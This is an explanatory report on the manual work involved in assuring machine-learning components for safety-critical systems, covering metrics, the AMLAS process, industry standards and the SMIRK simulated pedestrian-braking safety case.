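# Manual Work in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Components

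## What has to be shown before a learned component can be trusted

Safety assurance means establishing justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft controls, railway signals and car brakes. Machine learning (ML) has complicated the job because an ML component, which is one part of a larger system, gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote. When such a component goes into a machine that can hurt people, its makers have to show that it is safe enough. People do much of that work themselves, arguing about what could go wrong, drawing boxes on thousands of images and looking through the model's mistakes.

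A pedestrian detector in a car is a convenient example. A camera sends the detector a stream of images. The detector is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. It draws a rectangle, called a bounding box, around whatever it classifies as a pedestrian and gives each box a confidence score. Other parts of the car combine the boxes with radar or other signals and decide whether to brake.

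Braking systems of this general type are on the road and still fail tests. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS, 2026) gave marginal or poor ratings to many of the first cargo vans and heavy pickups in its crash-avoidance tests, which include pedestrian scenarios. Because each rating covers the whole vehicle, including its sensors, software and brakes, it cannot show whether the detector was at fault. The detector therefore needs separate evidence.

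### Why checking the code is not enough

In ordinary software assurance, engineers first write a specification of what each function must do. They trace the code back to it, then analyse and test the code. If a test fails, a programmer can usually find and correct the faulty lines.

A neural network's code can pass all of this while the detector misses a child, because the code only multiplies and adds numbers and may do so perfectly. Nobody has written down what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible image. Between the examples, engineers have to assume that similar inputs will get suitably similar outputs. Sometimes the network learns the wrong regularity.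 The National Academies cite a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background.

Some mathematical methods can prove that small changes to an image leave a network's output unchanged, but they cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks, so verification relies on testing instead. Even a successful proof may reveal little about how the component will behave on the road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which sets out a process for building the safety case of an ML component, notes that a guarantee for pixel changes below 0.06 around one image tells the user hardly anything about how the component will perform in rain.

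Testing exposes failures but does not show how to fix them, and Hawkins and colleagues note that it is hard to work out how to change the model to do so. There is no faulty line of code to edit, so developers change the data or the training settings and train again. This produces a new model that may fail somewhere else.

The errors also never disappear entirely. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, still describe "long-tail faults", rare failures that in their view make ML components unsuitable for safety-critical tasks without a verifiable monitor. So the makers of a detector cannot promise that it is correct. They have to show how often it fails, under which conditions and with what consequences, and that the rest of the car can handle those failures.

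### From a hazard to a trained model

The work begins with a hazard analysis of the car, in which engineers list the ways the system could cause harm and judge how bad each would be. The two obvious hazards of an emergency brake for pedestrians are that the car fails to brake for a person and that it brakes hard for no reason. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), a safety case for a simulated braking system, rated a missed pedestrian as more severe than unwanted braking, but also as highly controllable, since the driver can still brake. The driver can do almost nothing about unwanted braking. Engineers have to consider both ratings because making a detector more likely to report a pedestrian usually reduces the first hazard and increases the second.

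Safety requirements come from the hazards and state what the system or component must do, or how rarely it may fail, to keep risk acceptable. An example from Hawkins and colleagues requires the detector, 50 metres from a crossing, to identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct position. A driver would understand this requirement, but somebody has to turn "identify" and "correct position" into numbers before a program can test it. In their worked version, no box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person, and the component must detect any person in the defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever the person's pose. None of these figures follows from the original requirement by logic alone. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they can state explicitly, and they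 doubt that anyone can write a complete set of concrete requirements for an open setting such as a street.

The requirements hold only within an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as place, weather, light and traffic, in which the makers intend the system to work safely. Restricting the ODD to daylight and dry roads makes the safety claim narrower and easier to support. The ODD also determines which images the team must collect, but it is hard to know which conditions to list. According to Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten*, the German motoring club ADAC tested six current car models and found that their emergency braking had trouble in the dark with pedestrians in reflective clothing. A list that included "night" and "pedestrian" but not clothing would have missed this case.

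The number of combinations to cover also grows quickly. For a system that reads 43 classes of road sign, Hawkins and colleagues consider seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That already gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few teams will have an image of every one, and they must explain why any gaps do not matter.

The data must then meet requirements of their own, which Hawkins and colleagues group under relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. For instance, drone images would be irrelevant to a car's camera, and a set with hardly any children in it would be unbalanced. Accuracy depends largely on labels, the answers recorded for each data item and used to score the model's output. For a detector, a label consists of a class name and a box drawn by a person. If the box is missing or badly placed, the model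 may learn the wrong thing. In a medical case that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model's errors fell by 30% in relative terms when retinal specialists settled their disagreements over the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

The team splits the data into three sets. Developers train models on the development data and compare candidate models on the internal test data. The verification data stay hidden from them, because a developer who has seen a failing image can always train a model to pass on that image without making it any better at the wider class of failure.

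Training is mostly machine time. A program adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs come close to the labels. People choose the type of network and the settings, and afterwards pick one model from several candidates. For verification, engineers independent of the developers run the chosen model on the hidden data and compare the results with the requirements.

### How a detector gets its score

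That comparison needs metrics, numbers computed from a model's outputs on test data. Those for detectors rest on three counts:

- A true positive (TP) is a predicted box that matches a labelled pedestrian closely enough.
- A false positive (FP) is a predicted box that matches no labelled pedestrian closely enough.
- A false negative (FN) is a labelled pedestrian that the detector missed.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are right, and recall is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector found:

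$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

"Closely enough" is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and labelled boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes each measure 10 units by 10 and one is shifted 4 units sideways, they overlap in a strip 6 wide and 10 high, which is 60 square units. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 60 = 140, so the IoU is 60/140, or 0.43. At the usual threshold of 0.5, this detection counts as a false positive, although the detector found the person. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a box of the right size fails if it is shifted sideways by more than a third of its width. A box shifted sideways by a fifth of its width and upwards by a fifth of its height also fails, with an IoU of 64/136, or 0.47.

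Borg and colleagues scored one detection as a false positive although it had an IoU of 0.4 with a real pedestrian. If that pedestrian had been on a collision course, braking would have been the right response. Newcomers to the project found this scoring hard to accept and asked, "how can a detected pedestrian ever be a FP?"

Teams also count false negatives differently. *Obstacle Detection for BVLOS Drones* (2021), which concerns drones that fly beyond their pilot's sight, counts any labelled box without an assigned detection as a false negative, so a loosely placed box can produce both a false positive and a false negative. Borg and colleagues count a false negative only where the image has a labelled pedestrian and no predicted box at all.

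For example, suppose a test set has 100 labelled pedestrians, each alone in an image. The detector boxes 90 of them well, boxes 6 loosely and misses 4. In other images, it puts 5 boxes on lamp posts. Precision is 90/101, or 0.89. Recall is 0.90 if the six loosely boxed people are counted as missed, and 90/94, or 0.96, if they are left out of the count. The detector would therefore fail a recall requirement of 0.93 under the first convention and pass it under the second.

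Both numbers also depend on the minimum confidence score at which the system accepts a box. With a lower cut-off, the detector reports more boxes, so recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall (*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors*, 2021). Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all classes, so for a detector whose only class is pedestrians, the two are equal.

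A single figure is useful for ranking models, but the detector in a car runs at one chosen cut-off, and averages hide poor results on small groups. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pedestrians are partly hidden. A detector that finds 99% of the others and only half of the hidden ones still has an overall recall of 98.5%. Engineers therefore also compute metrics for each slice, a subset of the data whose items share a feature, such as all partly hidden pedestrians. This works only for features that somebody thought to record.

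### Looking at the errors, and arguing from them

Metrics count a model's errors but do not describe them, so people inspect the errors to decide whether each is real, whether it is dangerous and what caused it. This work is called error review or error inspection. Both terms refer to the model's errors, although reviewers also find some human mistakes.

Every false positive adds one to the count, whatever its effect on safety. One could be the loose box with an IoU of 0.43, where braking would have been correct. Another could be a pedestrian whom the labeller overlooked, in which case the model was right and the label needs correcting. A third could be a box around a traffic cone in the lane, which might make the car brake hard in front of a lorry. Misses vary just as much. A pedestrian who disappears behind a post for a frame or two matters little if the system retains the earlier detection,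 as Hawkins and colleagues suggest, but a person whom the detector never registers is a real hazard.

The team uses the causes it finds to decide what to do next. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, developers study the misclassified images, notice that bright sunlight raises the failure rate and go back to collect more sunlit images. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes the same loop for verification, in which the team returns to the data or to training when a model fails. The team logs the errors it expects to remain so that the designers of the surrounding system can plan for them.

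All of this goes into the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. The top-level claim might be, for example, that the detector meets its safety requirements within the ODD. It depends on other claims, such as that the requirements address the hazards and that the verification data represent the roads in question. Each branch of the argument ends in evidence, such as test results, records of data checks, or minutes of a review.

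In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, which Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes as built around a safety-case approach. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the Japanese co-chair of the working group had told the forum in March that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests. This makes assurance depend more on people who can judge whether a safety argument holds.

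### Three kinds of labour

The human work in this chain differs in what makes it grow. Some of it is judgement made once per project: identifying hazards, drawing the limits of the ODD, setting requirements and choosing metrics and thresholds. It takes scarce expertise, but doubling the number of images does not double it. Work on each data item, chiefly labelling and checking labels, grows with the size of the data set. Work repeated whenever the model changes grows with the number of versions, and includes verification, a fresh look at the errors and an update of the safety case. As a rough account,

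$$H \approx J + nt + vR$$

where H is the total hours, J the hours of project judgement, n the number of data items, t the time spent on each, v the number of model versions and R the hours that each version demands.

These categories overlap slightly. A bad verification result can force a team to reopen its requirements, so work classed as done once is sometimes repeated. Error review belongs partly to the work on items, because people look at errors one at a time, and partly to the work on versions, because a retrained model makes different errors. If we assume, for illustration, that a reviewer needs one minute per error, 1,000 errors would take about 17 hours, and ten versions with as many errors each would take about 170 hours.

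Teams keep producing new versions of the component after the car goes on sale. Hawkins and colleagues require teams to repeat the whole deployment stage, including integration tests, for every update. The National Academies expect updates to be routine, since a system on open roads will keep encountering things that its training data lacked. Each update can mean collecting and labeling new data and verifying another model.

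## What standards and guidance leave to people

A team that wants to spend less effort on each new version has to know which steps it cannot skip. Standards and guidance documents list those steps and sometimes name the people who must carry them out. AMLAS, which the University of York first issued in February 2021, is free to read and voluntary to follow, but a team that follows it must complete every element marked "shall". Its six stages contain 17 activities, which use or produce 34 artefacts (documents, data sets and models, lettered A to HH).

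### The 17 activities of AMLAS

In Stage 1, safety engineers decide how much of the car's safety depends on the component. If a radar can also trigger the brakes, they may set less strict requirements for the detector. They may also count on the driver to step in, but then Hawkins and colleagues expect them to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.

In Stage 2, the team turns the result into requirements on the model's outputs. The requirements have to weigh errors by how dangerous they are rather than just count them, because reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than reading it as 30. Human drivers weigh such differences without writing them down, so domain experts and developers have to agree on what risk is tolerable, typically over several rounds. Experts then review the requirements, or engineers simulate a system that obeys them and observe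 how it behaves.

In Stage 3, the team specifies what the data must contain, then collects, labels and checks them. Hawkins and colleagues suggest, for example, that at least three people should agree on each label in satellite images of bush fires, and that a clinician should look through a random sample of artificially altered MRI scans. The first check roughly triples the labelling work, while the work in the second depends on the sample size. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later account of AMLAS, still describes labelling in its road-sign example as "predominantly manual". Because the images came from Germany and the car was meant for British roads, somebody also had to find and remove the irrelevant signs.

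In Stage 4, developers train several candidate models, test them and choose one. The test scores do not always determine which one is best. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five models that all reach the minimum accuracy for every class of object, but each is most accurate on a different class. Someone has to decide which class matters most, and the answer may differ between town and country roads.

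Stage 5 is verification, in which each safety requirement is checked by at least one test or proof. The people who collect the verification data look for realistic ways to make the model fail.

In Stage 6, engineers build the model into the car, predict the errors it will still make and design the system to cope with them. For example, the car could take a majority vote over several consecutive frames. If a detector is right in 80% of frames and its errors are independent, a majority of five frames will be right 94% of the time. But frames taken a fraction of a second apart look much alike, and a detector that misses a person in one will often miss the same person in the next, so an engineer has to find out how much the vote helps.

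Each stage ends with a separate activity in which the team fills in an argument pattern, a template for that part of the safety case.

The table sorts the activities by their main output. An activity counts as computation if a program can produce the output once people have chosen the settings. It counts as item work if people handle data items one at a time, so the hours of work grow with the amount of data. It counts as judgement if the output is a decision or a reason that somebody must defend.

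| Activity | Class | Work that remains, or grounds for dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the assurance scope | Judgement | Deciding how much risk the component carries |
| 3. Develop the safety requirements | Judgement | Turning words such as "identify" into numbers |
| 4. Validate the safety requirements | Judgement | Simulation can replace part of the expert review |
| 6. Define the data requirements | Judgement | Deciding which conditions the data must cover |
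| 7. Generate the data | Item work | Programs can add altered copies of images |
| 8. Validate the data | Item work | Programs can count gaps, but people check labels |
| 10. Create the model | Computation | Choosing the type of network and its settings |
| 11. Test the model | Computation | Studying errors and choosing among candidates |
| 13. Verify the model | Computation | Picking hard cases and interpreting failures |
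| 15. Integrate the model | Judgement | Predicting errors and planning the car's response |
| 16. Test the integration | Computation | Choosing scenarios and driving test vehicles |
| 2, 5, 9, 12, 14, 17. Fill in the argument patterns | Judgement | Software can assemble the documents |

By this rule, eleven activities are judgement, four are computation and two are item work. Activities 11 and 13 are the most open to dispute, because a program computes the scores but somebody has to look at the failed images to find the cause. AMLAS has no separate activity for this error review. It is spread over testing, verification and the log of expected errors in Stage 6, so a manager who plans from the list of activities could easily leave it out of the budget.

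Software could also do the six argument activities. York's web page on the method, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, offers a prototype tool from 2022 that assembles the safety case automatically as users add artefacts. But the patterns also call for written justifications, such as why the internal test results are good enough, and these are harder to automate.

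Of the 34 artefacts, 24 are documents: six completed arguments, five sets of results, four logs, and nine descriptions, requirements or justifications. The other ten are the six blank argument patterns, the three data sets and the model. Paterson and colleagues raise the totals to 18 activities and 36 artefacts, and replace the log of erroneous behaviour with a log of assumptions about deployment.

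These counts don't measure effort. Hawkins and colleagues don't estimate hours for any activity, and labelling 50,000 images could take longer than all eleven judgement activities together. A list of duties is also not evidence that the prescribed reviews find faults. In 2025, Paterson and colleagues were still evaluating AMLAS in case studies, which they expected to give qualitative insights into whether it is feasible and effective. Their open questions included how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data requirements on safety grounds.

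### What two manufacturers found hard

Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, compared AMLAS with the practice of two medical software companies. The review was led from NHS Digital, then the technology body of England's health service. One company's model helps radiologists decide whether to recall a patient after a mammogram, and the other's identifies patients at high risk of needing unplanned care. Each company took part in three one-hour workshops.

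Both companies expected to be able to complete the first stage, but neither was deriving requirements for its model from the safety of the whole system. They worked from performance metrics and assumed that a more accurate model was safer, although average performance can hide poor results for some types of patient. They also set no explicit safety requirements for their data. The second company said that extra data for verification might be hard to get, and Laher and colleagues add that keeping it from the developers is also a practical problem.

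People's time was another difficulty. Everyone agreed that clinicians should be involved throughout, but they are hard to get hold of, so the review considers involving them only at selected points or creating dedicated posts. The second company warned that engineers may see safety as extra work that distracts from their real job. It proposed that engineers identify the stages that most affect performance and log only changes to those stages.

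The participants wanted most logging to be automatic. A program can easily record that a developer raised a threshold from 0.4 to 0.5, but the developer has to type in the reason, which AMLAS also requires and which a later reviewer most needs. Automation could therefore remove much of the record-keeping, but developers would still have to explain their changes.

Two companies are a small sample, and the review was not independent. Its authors included one of AMLAS's developers and employees of two health-technology companies, and the programme behind AMLAS paid for it. The participants also talked through the process instead of carrying it out, so their answers are partly predictions of what would be difficult.

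### Standards for cars, aircraft and medical devices

Car makers work mainly with documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that work as built but are not good enough for the situation, such as a detector that misses people in the dark. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both to AI.

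ISO/PAS 8800 offers principles from which each project has to build its own safety argument. It does not set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because, according to ISO, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The document also excludes hazard analysis because that belongs to the safety engineering of the whole vehicle.

Both documents are due to change. ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to its "to be revised" stage in February 2026, and a new edition of ISO 21448 was at the working-draft stage in July. DIN, the German standards body, says in *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* that work on a companion report began in June.

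UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision, so it would not cover an emergency brake that only assists a driver. The third edition was still the latest in June 2026.

In aviation, the rules for ML are newer. In November 2025, EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, opened a consultation on its proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It plans a second proposal in 2026 to extend the framework to the rules for particular fields of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). Two industry bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, have worked since 2019 on a joint guideline for aircraft systems that contain ML. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the guideline was still a draft in August 2025, with publication planned for June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the list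 of documents from its AI working group, lists June 2027 as the target for the supporting material.

All of these documents leave the manufacturer, or in aviation the company applying for approval, to define the operating conditions and analyze errors. Under ISO 21448, engineers search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as a low sun, that can lead the system to behave dangerously. Under ISO/PAS 8800, they refine the description of the inputs the AI system must handle, and later base a safety analysis on the test results. A medical device maker states the intended use, including which patients and scanners the device is meant for. Each company decides which of its staff do this work, and how many.

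The rules on independent review differ more. ISO 26262 requires more independence as risk increases. A colleague who did not write the document can do some reviews, but the safety assessment of the most critical functions needs someone from outside the responsible department, with separate management and resources. UL 4600 combines the developer's self-assessment with a check by an independent assessor, who may work for the same company. Aircraft and many medical devices also need approval from a public authority. DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, sets 71 objectives for the company developing the most critical software and requires independence for 30 of them. Hawkins and colleagues ask for more independence for more critical models, with verification engineers from another team or organisation if necessary.

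Independent checking adds labour by design, because a second person has to understand work that someone else has already done. A company cannot save that effort by making the developers' checks of their own work more efficient.

### When people must check a tool's output

A tool saves labour only to the extent that people can rely on its output without repeating the work. Tool qualification means showing that they can. Part 8 of ISO 26262 sets the rules for road vehicles. Engineers assess whether a fault in the tool could put an error into the product or leave one undetected and, if so, how likely they would be to notice. The answers give a tool confidence level from 1 to 3. Level 1 tools need no qualification, but the team has to qualify tools at levels 2 and 3, for example by testing them against their requirements or examining how their makers developed them.

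Suppose a program sorts a detector's errors and discards those it classifies as harmless, including one in which the detector really missed a child. If a reviewer looks at every discarded error, they will probably catch the program's mistake and the program can stay at level 1, but the reviewer has then done the whole job by hand. If nobody looks, the program falls under level 3, and the team has to qualify it before relying on it.

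DO-178C similarly requires a team to qualify a tool that eliminates, reduces or automates a required step if nobody verifies the tool's output. A companion document, DO-330, sets five levels of rigour for this qualification. The strictest applies to tools, such as flight code generators, whose output becomes part of the most critical software. The most lenient usually applies to tools that can miss errors but can't introduce them.

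Checking an unqualified tool's output can still be quicker than working without the tool. If a reviewer needs a minute to work out the cause of an error but only 20 seconds to confirm a cause the tool suggests, 1,000 errors take less than six hours instead of about 17. These times are invented, and the saving is worth having only if 20 seconds are enough to notice a wrong suggestion, which automation bias makes less likely.

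Checking a random sample takes even less work, but it can miss mistakes. If a reviewer checks 300 of the tool's decisions and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the decisions are wrong. Among 10,000 decisions, that could still mean nearly 100 mistakes, and whether the team can accept them depends on what kind of mistakes they are.

Tools that use ML are harder to qualify because their makers, like the makers of the detector, cannot fully specify what the tool should do. ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on confidence in the software used to develop AI, but ISO states that the document gives no specific guidelines for tools that use AI methods. Hawkins and colleagues mention tool qualification only in passing, as a possible model for approving simulators. A company that wants an ML tool to take over error review therefore has to work out for itself much of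 the case for the tool.

### What a new version reopens

Because a retrained model may fail on images that the old one handled well, developers cannot reuse the old test results. If they retrain with new settings on the same data, at least ten of the 34 artefacts in AMLAS need updating. These are the model, the results of internal testing, verification and integration testing, the logs of development, verification and erroneous behaviour, and the arguments for learning, verification and deployment. If they also use new training data, four more need updating: the development data, the log of how the team produced them, the results of checking them and the data argument. The hazard analysis and the safety requirements need no update if the car and its operating conditions are unchanged.

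Verification data sometimes need renewing too. When a model fails verification, the developers want to see the failed images, but once they do, the set is no longer an independent test. The team can keep the images hidden and describe the failures to the developers only in general terms, or it can obtain new data.

Smaller changes can also require people to repeat work. Paterson and colleagues describe a model that engineers compress to run on a vehicle's small onboard computer. They have not retrained the model, but compression stores its numbers less precisely and may make it worse at its task, so the team repeats the verification on that computer. The makers of a system that supports prostate cancer diagnosis had to revisit their original hazard analysis after deployment because they had missed a hazard during design. The system could classify a sample correctly but mark too little of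 the tissue.

Some manufacturers limit this work by changing the model less often. The mammogram company in the review by Laher and colleagues freezes its model before deployment and then monitors it. If a later change affects the safety requirements of the wider system, a team from several disciplines has to discuss and approve it. The company still tests the frozen model at each new screening site and recalibrates it if necessary.

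In the United States, medical device manufacturers can get the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will collect data, retrain, test and release each new version, and assesses the benefits and risks. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For instance, a manufacturer of software that reads mammograms might get approval to retrain it on images from new scanners, provided each version reaches a fixed sensitivity on a separate test set.

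If a new version stays within the plan and passes the agreed tests, the manufacturer can release it without preparing another application and waiting for a decision. The manufacturer and the FDA settle the tests and thresholds once, at the start, instead of for every version. People still have to label the new scans, run the tests and investigate failures. Extending a mammogram reader to ultrasound images would fall outside the plan and generally need a new application.

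## A complete safety case published in the open

One Swedish project applied all of AMLAS and published the result. Over two years, people from four companies, a university and a research institute built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system that exists only in a driving simulator. They released its code, its data and all 34 AMLAS artefacts. Borg and colleagues believe this was the first complete use of AMLAS by anyone other than its developers, though the developers held a workshop for the team.

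The team deliberately kept the ODD very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road between green fields, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Even so, the journal article that presents the safety case is 69 pages long.

### How the simulated brake works

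SMIRK uses a radar to track objects in front of the car. If the car would hit one within four seconds at current speeds and directions, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a pedestrian detector. The detector is YOLOv5s, a small open-source model from a family first released in 2020. When it finds a pedestrian, two more programs check the result before the car brakes with full force. One applies simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. The other is an out-of-distribution detector, which rejects inputs unlike the training data.

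SMIRK needs this last check because the pedestrian detector sometimes mistakes a cone or a pyramid for a person. The out-of-distribution detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a much smaller set of numbers and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds familiar kinds of images well and others badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy indicates an unfamiliar object. Engineers had to choose its input by trial and error. When they used the whole camera image, a cone affected the difference too little to stand out from the surrounding fields, so they switched to the contents of the predicted box. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting it in every later frame.

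### The hazard workshop and the document inspections

The work began with an online workshop, where people from all six organisations discussed and identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian and braking for something else (ghost braking). The team then wrote requirements for both. It took the 93% accuracy figure from the worked example in AMLAS and adapted most of the other figures from an earlier study of pedestrian crossings. Tests showed that a detector could reach 93%, but Borg and colleagues do not derive the figure from an acceptable risk to pedestrians.

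The team put two documents, the system requirements and the plan for the data, through a Fagan inspection. This is a formal procedure for finding mistakes in documents and code, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. It has six steps:

1. Planning: the authors finish the document and invite reviewers.
2. Overview: the lead authors explain the document and introduce a checklist. They ask each reviewer to read from a particular perspective that suits their expertise.
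3. Preparation: each reviewer reads the document alone and notes questions and faults.
4. Meeting: two weeks later, everyone goes through the entire document together, compares findings and records the issues.
5. Rework: the authors correct the document.
6. Follow-up: the reviewers who raised an issue check that the correction solves it.

During the rework, the team also estimated how much was left to find, using capture-recapture, a technique that biologists use to count wild animals. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds $n_1$ faults, another finds $n_2$, and $m$ faults are on both lists, the estimated total is

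$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

With 20 faults on one list, 15 on the other and 10 on both, the estimated total is 30. The two reviewers have found 25 between them, so about 5 remain. The formula assumes that the reviewers worked independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If some are harder to find, the true total is probably higher.

Inspecting the requirements led the team to add two more, that the detector must find pedestrians of any size and of any appearance. Both were good additions, because many of the later errors involved small, distant children and a construction worker. The paper does not report how many issues the reviewers raised or how many hours they spent. They had two weeks before the meeting, but a reviewer may have needed only an afternoon.

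### Images that nobody had to label

Scripts generated all the data. The simulator had eight human characters, including a child and a construction worker, and each appeared in 616 scenarios. Of these, 560 covered every combination of four speeds, seven angles, ten distances and the two sides of the road. In the other 56, the character walked along the road. In another 100 scenarios, cones, cubes and other shapes moved across the road. For every frame, the simulator recorded which pixels belonged to the pedestrian, and a script converted them into a bounding box.

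This removed what is often the largest manual task. The internal test and verification sets alone contain 337,851 images of pedestrians. Labeling them by hand would have taken about 940 hours, assuming ten seconds per box.

Programs did much of the checking too. They confirmed that every box lay inside its image, that the pedestrians' distances ranged from 10 to 100 metres, and that the colours of new images matched those of earlier ones, a check that would expose a picture taken at night. People reviewed the scripts and a sample of the images, but Borg and colleagues do not give the sample's size. The team also compared its mix of characters with Swedish accident statistics, in which men accounted for 57% of pedestrian deaths and women for 31%. A program can report such percentages, but the team had to choose its own, and it settled on 50% men and 37.5% women, partly to avoid a detector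 that works less well for women.

Simulation reduced the manual work by leaving out most of what a real camera would record. Little in the scenes varies except the clouds, and an object appears only if someone has scripted it. The team had to add pictures of cylinders before the detector could tell pedestrians from simple shapes. Borg and colleagues say that how to specify such counterexamples for simulated data remains an open question. Footage from a real road would include bins, statues and horses without any scripting, but people would have to label the pedestrians in it.

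### Deciding which model is best

Training ran automatically for ten passes through the data, but the team had to choose the fitness function, the formula that scored each candidate model and determined which version to keep.

YOLOv5's standard fitness function gives a weight of 0.1 to average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and 0.9 to the mean of average precision over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so it strongly favours tight bounding boxes. The SMIRK team used only average precision at 0.5.

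Suppose one model scores 0.99 at the 0.5 threshold and averages 0.70 over all ten thresholds, while another scores 0.97 and 0.80. The standard formula gives them 0.729 and 0.817, so it ranks the second higher. SMIRK's formula ranks the first higher because it is better at finding people, even though its boxes fit less well. That preference seems right for a braking system, but the team's stated reason for the formula was that a simple measure is easier for an assessor to understand. The formula could also have rewarded equal performance for men and women or for different body sizes. Since any such formula builds trade-offs into the model, Borg and colleagues advise the whole project team to agree on it.

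The choice takes little work compared with labelling, and a team may need to make it only once. It can still change which errors people have to examine later.

### What the errors were

Engineers from Infotiv, a partner company that did not help develop the model, led the verification. They ran the detector on 208,884 images of a businesswoman, a child, a construction worker, cubes and pyramids. None of these were in the training data. The table gives the results for four requirements, with and without the out-of-distribution detector.

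| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With out-of-distribution detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correctly boxed pedestrian, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| False positives per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% (330) | 0.015% (23) |
| Missed pedestrians, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% (165) | 3.2% (2,927) |
| Sequences of five frames with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

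The detector alone produced twice as many false positives as the requirement allowed. The counts for the separate groups imply that 306 of its 330 false positives were cubes or pyramids and 24 were real people whose bounding boxes fit badly. The out-of-distribution detector rejected all the shapes and one of the people, leaving 23 false positives. All 23 were people, so braking would be right if they were on a collision course.

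A script could sort these errors because the simulator records what is in every image. With photographs from a real road, a person would have to check 330 boxes. The human work here was deciding that a loose box around a real person does not count as ghost braking, and that one decision covered all 23.

Borg and colleagues write that most of the remaining false positives were distant children, who fill only a few pixels. Their counts support this beyond 80 metres, which is outside the ODD, where children account for 507 of 510 false positives. Within 80 metres, only 5 of the 23 false positives were children, and 21 of the 23 occurred within 50 metres. The count for people cut off by the edge of the picture is also 21, so these are probably the same cases. The cause doesn't change whether the car should brake, but it does affect the remedy. More pixels might help with distant children, while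 people half out of view need a wider camera angle.

The out-of-distribution detector also rejected real pedestrians whom the first detector had boxed correctly. It did this in 2,762 images, about nine for every shape it removed within 80 metres. The ratio would differ on a real road, because 97% of the verification images contain a pedestrian. These rejections raised the miss rate to 3.2%, which is 18 times the earlier rate but still below the 7% limit.

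Most of these new misses were of the construction worker, probably because his clothes looked too unlike anything in the training data. Misses of him rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the businesswoman rose from 74 to 87 and misses of the child from 4,126 to 4,329. In internal testing, the out-of-distribution detector had added only 20 misses within 50 metres, but the people in those images were a casually dressed woman and a man in business-casual clothes, much like the characters in the training data. Using separate characters for verification exposed a problem that testing on more images of the same two people would probably have missed.

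Another problem is that the last row of the table uses a looser limit than the written requirement. In 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector must not miss a pedestrian more than once, so at most 1% of sequences may fail. The published results use a limit of 3%. The component failed in 2.3% of sequences, so it passes the test but does not meet the written requirement. The paper does not explain the difference and reports that the verification found all requirements met.

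### Agreeing on what counts as an error

The project spent "substantial time" on reaching a common understanding of these measures, and Borg and colleagues expect other teams to need it too. Some of the difficulty came from false positives that are real pedestrians, which confused newcomers, and some came from the false positive rate. That measure, familiar in other fields, divides false alarms by all the cases where an alarm would be wrong. An object detector has no such total, because every empty patch of road is a place where it correctly drew no box. The team therefore counted false positives per image. It also reserved the term "false positive" for the model and used "ghost braking" for the car, and it recommends internal training in these terms.

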